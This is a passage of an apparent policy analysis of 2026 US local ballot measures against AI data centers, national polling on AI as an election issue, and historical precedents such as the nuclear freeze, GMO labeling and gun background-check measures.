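Polls that offer a neutral answer find less opposition. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC poll in which 63% opposed a nearby AI data center, 13% supported one, and about a quarter took neither side. Similarly, FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports an October poll by Ohio Northern University in which 55% of Ohio adults opposed data centers in their communities and 57% supported legal restrictions, including caps on power use. Ohio's bans won with 61% to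 82% of the vote. The polls would lead us to expect results like these, because a ballot has no "neither" option and undecided people can skip the question.

The towns that voted weren't a random sample, however. Residents usually organize a measure after a company proposes a project nearby, which means many voters had a particular site in mind. A Stockton University poll, which Lundry reports, found that New Jersey voters were more opposed to data centers closer to home. They split 40% to 40% on data centers in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. The 260,000 votes are also a tiny number compared with the roughly 110 million that Americans cast in the 2022 midterms. The evidence that people across the country feel the same way comes from the exit polls and other national surveys.

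### Bans won by more than procedures did

Lundry averaged the vote for the restrictive side by type of measure. The average was 78% for blanket bans, 74% for moratoriums and 71% for bans above a certain size or power demand. It was only 51%, or 57% without Harwood, for five measures that set up a procedure without mentioning data centers, such as township zoning or a public vote on big developments.

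That is the reverse of polls on AI models, where rules usually get more support than bans. The results differ because nobody in these towns had to choose between a ban and a set of rules. In AIPI's June poll, a local ban lost a third of its support when respondents were also offered an option with guardrails.

Voters had no general dislike of conditions, either. In Perry, Ohio, 87% approved a rule that makes developers of very large data centers post a bond to back their promises on jobs and tax revenue before they get a tax break. Voters had to work out what the procedural measures would do to a data center because those measures, unlike the Perry rule, didn't name data centers.

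Harwood's rule is the closest of the 41 to the AI rules in national polls. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the rule would have required the city to obtain an independent professional review, hold a public hearing and issue written findings backed by evidence before approving a large industrial project. Verasight found 89% support for independent review of AI models, but Harwood's voters rejected the rule by 325 to 105.

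Several things specific to Harwood worked against the rule. It wouldn't have affected the data center already under construction there, so it offered the project's opponents little. The mayor and the local chamber of commerce campaigned against it (Thornton and Ford, 2026, *Only one town out of dozens voted in favor of data centres*). A councilman feared that the developer would respond by trying to remove its site from the city, depriving Harwood of the tax revenue. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the rule, blamed the city's description of it on the ballot and said that "even I would've voted no".

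The one independent review that faced organized opposition from local leaders lost by three to one in a town of about 800 people. That result is weak evidence about the country, but the town's voters heard something much closer to a real campaign than any survey respondent does.

A second result in favor of a data center came on December 1 in Clarksville, Arkansas, where voters let the city issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center already under construction, according to Platt (2026), in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*. The vote was on financing, and McCauley notes that it was not a direct vote on whether to build the center.

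### What happened after the votes

In Sprigg Township, Ohio, voters adopted zoning with 53% of the vote, which was the township's only way to get a say over an Amazon data center. At the first meeting after the election, residents asked the trustees for a one-year moratorium. The trustees took no action, and Amazon's lawyers gave notice that it would seek to continue under the new rules (WCPO's *Adams County data center moratorium hits trustee roadblock during raucus meeting* (2026)).

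State law often protects projects that are already approved, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), so many of the new limits will affect only later ones. WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026) reports that an official of the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, said it would also try to work with communities to remove some of the bans.

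Voters in Piqua, Ohio, recalled three city commissioners after the city approved a Meta project, with at least 70% voting for each recall. In Urbana, 73% voted to recall the mayor.

### Between 1% and 56% of voters

People can oppose a data center without choosing a member of Congress because of it. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, for instance when they vote. The 2026 polls seem to give very different results on the salience of AI.

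| Poll, fall 2026 | What voters had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | rate AI and data centers as a factor in their vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| Pew, October | rate AI's importance to their vote | 44% very important |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 29 – November 2 | rate limits on data centers | 42% very important or most important |
| TrueDot.ai, October | pick the most important of 15 issues | 3% data centers |
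| New York Times/Siena, October | name the most important issue | under 1% AI and data centers |
| Cygnal, after the election | say what drove their vote | 1% AI |

*The NBC and TrueDot.ai figures come from Lundry and the Times/Siena figure from the Cato Institute.*

The first three pollsters had voters rate each issue separately, so a voter could call any number of them important. In the NBC poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran, 73% immigration enforcement and 56% AI and data centers. If the same voters rated all five, the average voter rated nearly four of them crucial or major (the shares add up to 382%). Voters therefore gave these ratings freely, and gave them to AI least often of the five issues.

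The other three pollsters made voters pick one issue, so a voter who ranks AI second counts the same as one who never thinks about it. The shares also have to add up to 100%. *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026) reports that 48% of registered voters in the Reuters/Ipsos poll named the cost of living as their top issue, which left at most 52% for all other issues combined.

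Journalists and advocates can pick whichever figure suits them. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) uses the exit poll to call data centers "a top issue" for a majority. The Newsweek article that reports Cygnal's 1% (Mills, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion in its headline, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Brent Buchanan, the founder of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, gave the 1% figure in a webinar. He also said that when his firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Voters can therefore rank AI last among their reasons for voting and still rank it high among the industries they want a crackdown on.

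#### An experiment on the question itself

TrueDot.ai measured part of the effect of question format in a split-ballot experiment on 1,952 registered voters. It asked a random half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, then asked "how much" only if they said yes. Of that whole half, 33% said data centers had influenced their vote.

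The gap was 24 points, whereas chance could produce a gap of about four points between halves of that size, or slightly more after weighting. The direct question presumes some influence, so answering "none" takes a little effort. The two-step version makes "no" as easy to answer as "yes".

OpenAI paid for the survey and would presumably prefer the lower figure. Random assignment makes the gap between the two wordings real whoever paid, but it doesn't show which wording is closer to the truth. Some people who cared about the issue probably said no to the first question because they had voted for their usual party.

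#### Did it change anyone's vote?

None of these questions can show whether an issue changes votes, because a voter can call data centers crucial and still vote as she always does. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most opponents of data centers backed Democrats, but Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centers, and Republican opponents mostly voted Republican.

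The survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo found in their August poll of 1,000 adults that opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographic traits. That is better evidence than a simple comparison, but people who had turned against President Trump for other reasons may also have turned against the data centers he promoted.

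People most often cite Ohio's Senate race. Sherrod Brown ran an advertisement calling his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him 50% to 45.1%. But Democrats gained seats across the country that day, including in places where nobody campaigned on data centers, so the result doesn't show what the advertisement contributed.

The better evidence that politicians have something to fear is in Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). It found that 61% of registered voters disliked it when leaders support building data centers near them (43% "a lot" and 18% "a little"), while 8% liked it. Even Republicans disliked it by about three to one. Politicians can notice that supporting nearby data centers pleases few voters even if the issue doesn't rank first.

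Legislators face less of that threat over rules for AI models. In an AP-NORC poll before the election, about four in ten registered voters wanted Congress to make new AI laws a high priority, compared with eight in ten for lowering living costs (National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*). A legislator who ignores a testing bill with 71% support probably risks much less than you would expect from that figure.

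### Which party do voters trust on AI?

In July, Pew asked adults which party they agreed with more on each of 12 issues. On AI policy, 23% chose the Republicans, 22% the Democrats and 51% neither, according to Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026). On the other 11 issues, the share choosing neither ranged from 21% to 33%.

AP-NORC's September poll added the option of trusting both parties equally. Nearly two in ten people chose it, while about four in ten trusted neither party. Only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, the Los Angeles Times reports. Most adults (67%) disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI.

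Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters in an exit poll by Hart Research, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). The sponsor, Climate Power, had an interest in the result because it campaigns against the fossil fuels that power many data centers. The poll also covered only battlegrounds, right after a campaign in which prominent Democrats had opposed data centers and Trump had defended them. So it doesn't contradict Pew's finding that the parties were tied on AI policy in general, which neither had yet claimed as its issue.

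When neither party is identified with a proposal, voters on both sides can support it without breaking with their party, but neither party expects to gain much by spending time on it. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, according to the Cato Institute, but a federal law would still need the signature of a president who has argued against slowing AI down.

### Why a building is easier to vote on than a model

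According to the Cato Institute, data centers were the closest that AI came to being directly on the ballot. Part of the reason is that American towns control land use, and many let residents force a vote on it. No town can regulate how a company in San Francisco trains a model, and the United States has no national referendum. About half the states let citizens put a law on the ballot, so a state vote on testing or liability is possible, but so far legislatures have handled those subjects.

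The harms of data centers are also easier to see. When TrueDot.ai asked voters what worried them most about them, 23% named higher electricity bills, 15% harm from AI, 15% strain on the power grid and 13% water use. The August survey in Talking Points Memo asked opponents to give their reasons in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28% of the answers and distrust of AI and its makers in 13%. Lundry concludes that voters were reacting to the cost of living, and that a data center was the part of it they could vote against.

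Compliance is also easy to check. Anyone can see whether a building exists, and an inspector can find out whether it draws more than 25 megawatts. By contrast, experts disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release, and most voters would have to trust someone else's answer.

Voters also give up little by opposing a local data center. A town that bans data centers keeps its access to ChatGPT, because the computers can be in another town. By 55% to 27%, supporters of Trump's MAGA movement in the CNBC poll wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI, but they opposed a data center within ten miles of their home by 40% to 29%. Under a national pause, they could not keep AI development going by having the data centers built in another town.

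In some places, nobody campaigned for the other side. When Monterey Park, California, voted on a ban in June, it had no formal opposition because the developer had withdrawn in March, according to Governing. AI companies would be unlikely to ignore a state ballot measure that regulated their models.

Attitudes to AI do play some part in opposition to data centers. In the CBS exit poll, voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed local data centers, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who took part in the Newsweek webinar, argued that broader anxiety about AI affected how people saw data centers. But a vote against a data center is a poor proxy for a vote on AI safety, because someone with no fear of AI may cast it to keep their electricity bill down.

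### Earlier demands that polled well

Older campaigns give a better idea of what happens when a popular national demand faces funded opposition. The nuclear freeze, labels on genetically modified food and background checks for gun buyers all had large majorities in polls before they were put to voters.

| Demand | Support in polls | Result at the ballot box |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on local data centers, 2026 | 72% to 76% opposed a local data center | about 73% for limits |
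| Nuclear freeze, 1982 | 72% | about 60%, winning in nine of ten states |
| Labels on genetically modified food, California, 2012 | 61% in September, 44% in late October | 48.6%, lost |
| Gun background checks, Maine, 2016 | over 80% in national polls | 48.2%, lost |
| Gun background checks, Nevada, 2016 | over 80% in national polls | 50.4%, won |

These falls give a rough way to adjust today's polls. Among Californians with an opinion, support for the food labels was 71% in September 2012 (61% in favor and 25% against), 22 points more than the measure received in November. In AIPI's June poll, 85% of voters with an opinion supported the bill on company safety tests. A fall of 22 points would leave it at 63%, and a fall as large as the one on background checks would leave it with slightly more than half. The pause in Politico's September poll had 61% support among Americans with an opinion,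 and it would lose in either case. These are only two precedents, and support for AI policies could change differently, but they suggest that a proposal needs far more than a bare majority in the polls to keep a majority through a campaign.

#### The nuclear freeze

The freeze was a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, drafted it in 1980. The freeze resembles an AI pause more closely than the other two demands do, because it would have halted a dangerous technology and depended on a rival doing the same.

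In May 1982, 72% of Americans supported a nuclear freeze in a CBS News/New York Times poll. Support dropped to about 30% when the pollsters asked about a freeze that would leave the Soviet Union with somewhat greater nuclear strength, and a large majority opposed one that would let either country cheat without the other finding out. Gallup asked about an "immediate, verifiable" freeze, and support stayed at around 70% or higher through 1984.

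Both results reflected sincere views. People wanted a freeze that worked but not one that the Soviet Union could exploit, and much of the political argument was about which kind was being proposed. President Ronald Reagan said a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage. Pollsters who ask about an AI pause have mostly not asked whether supporters would still want one if China didn't pause, or if nobody could detect a secret training run.

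Voters in ten states considered a nuclear freeze in 1982, and only Arizona rejected it. Wisconsin approved it with about 76% of the vote, but California, where the opposition was better organized, approved it with only about 52%. The votes did not commit the government to a freeze. California's measure, for example, required the governor to write to the president and other officials.

In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202. After Democrats gained seats that November, the House passed one in May 1983 by 278 to 149, but only after adding an amendment that would end the freeze if the United States and the Soviet Union didn't go on to agree on reductions. Later that month it voted to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate blocked the freeze in October by 58 to 40. A year later Reagan won 49 states against Walter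 Mondale, who supported the freeze.

The polls correctly showed that most Americans liked the idea of a freeze, but they were a poor predictor of what Congress would do, since members could vote for a resolution asking the president to negotiate and then vote for the missile. Popular AI bills have also failed late in the process, as SB 1047 did when California's governor vetoed it. The freeze campaign may have had effects beyond the votes in Congress, and historians still disagree about how far it pushed Reagan toward the arms talks that produced a treaty in 1987.

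#### Labels on genetically modified food

California's Proposition 37 would have required labels on many foods made with genetically modified ingredients. In September 2012, a poll by the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times found 61% of voters in favor and 25% opposed. By late October, the same pollsters found 44% in favor and 42% opposed. The measure lost in November with 48.6% of the vote.

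Opponents ran most of their advertising between the two polls. Monsanto, DuPont and other food and farming companies spent about $46 million, roughly five times as much as the supporters. They said the measure would raise grocery bills, invite lawsuits against small businesses and exempt too many products, including restaurant meals. They rarely argued that people had no right to know what was in their food.

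Each of those criticisms concerned the text of the measure, so someone who had told a pollster in September that labels were a good idea could accept all of them and vote no without changing their mind about labels. An opponent of an AI testing bill could likewise criticize its exemptions for some companies and the fees auditors would charge, without arguing against safety.

Much of the original support was also shallow. In a 2015 survey by Oklahoma State University, about 80% of respondents supported mandatory labels on food containing DNA, nearly as many as supported labels on genetically modified food. Almost all food contains DNA, so many were probably just agreeing that they should be told about something that sounded worrying.

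The campaign eventually led to a law, though a weaker one than its supporters wanted. Vermont's legislature passed a labeling requirement in 2014. Two years later Congress replaced it with a national standard that barred states from setting their own rules and let companies provide the information through a code that shoppers scan with a phone. Supporters of state AI laws fear that federal preemption would have the same result.

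#### Background checks on gun sales

Federal law requires licensed gun dealers, but not private sellers, to check a buyer's background. For years, between 80% and 90% of Americans have told pollsters that every buyer should be checked. In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, a Senate proposal to extend the checks to gun shows and online sales received 54 votes, six fewer than it needed to overcome a filibuster.

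In 2016, Maine and Nevada voted on ballot measures to require background checks for private gun sales. Maine's measure lost with 48.2% of the vote. Nevada's won by fewer than 10,000 votes out of 1.1 million and carried only the county that includes Las Vegas. In *Voters Say They Want Gun Control. Their Votes Say Something Different* (2022), Nate Cohn of the New York Times used national polls to estimate support of more than 80% in both states, over 30 points above the actual results.

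Supporters heavily outspent opponents in both states, so money can't explain this gap as it might in California. The wording explains some of it. Most gun owners accept the principle of "background checks for all gun buyers," as a pollster would phrase it. But the measures covered transfers as well as sales, and opponents warned that lending a rifle to a friend could make someone a criminal. Most county sheriffs in both states opposed the measures, and rural voters were likely to trust a sheriff on the subject.

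Party and identity probably mattered too. People could tell a pollster they favored background checks without taking anyone's side, but by November 2016 a yes vote put them on the side of Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, whose organization financed the campaigns. Most AI proposals aren't yet linked to a public figure or party in this way. In one poll, SB 1047's lead shrank after respondents heard which public figures supported and opposed it.

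Nevada's measure passed but didn't produce working checks at first. It relied on the FBI to run them, but the FBI declined, and the state's attorney general declared the law unenforceable. The legislature had to pass a replacement in 2019. In Maine, the legislature extended checks to advertised private sales in 2024, eight years after voters had said no and six months after a gunman killed 18 people in Lewiston.
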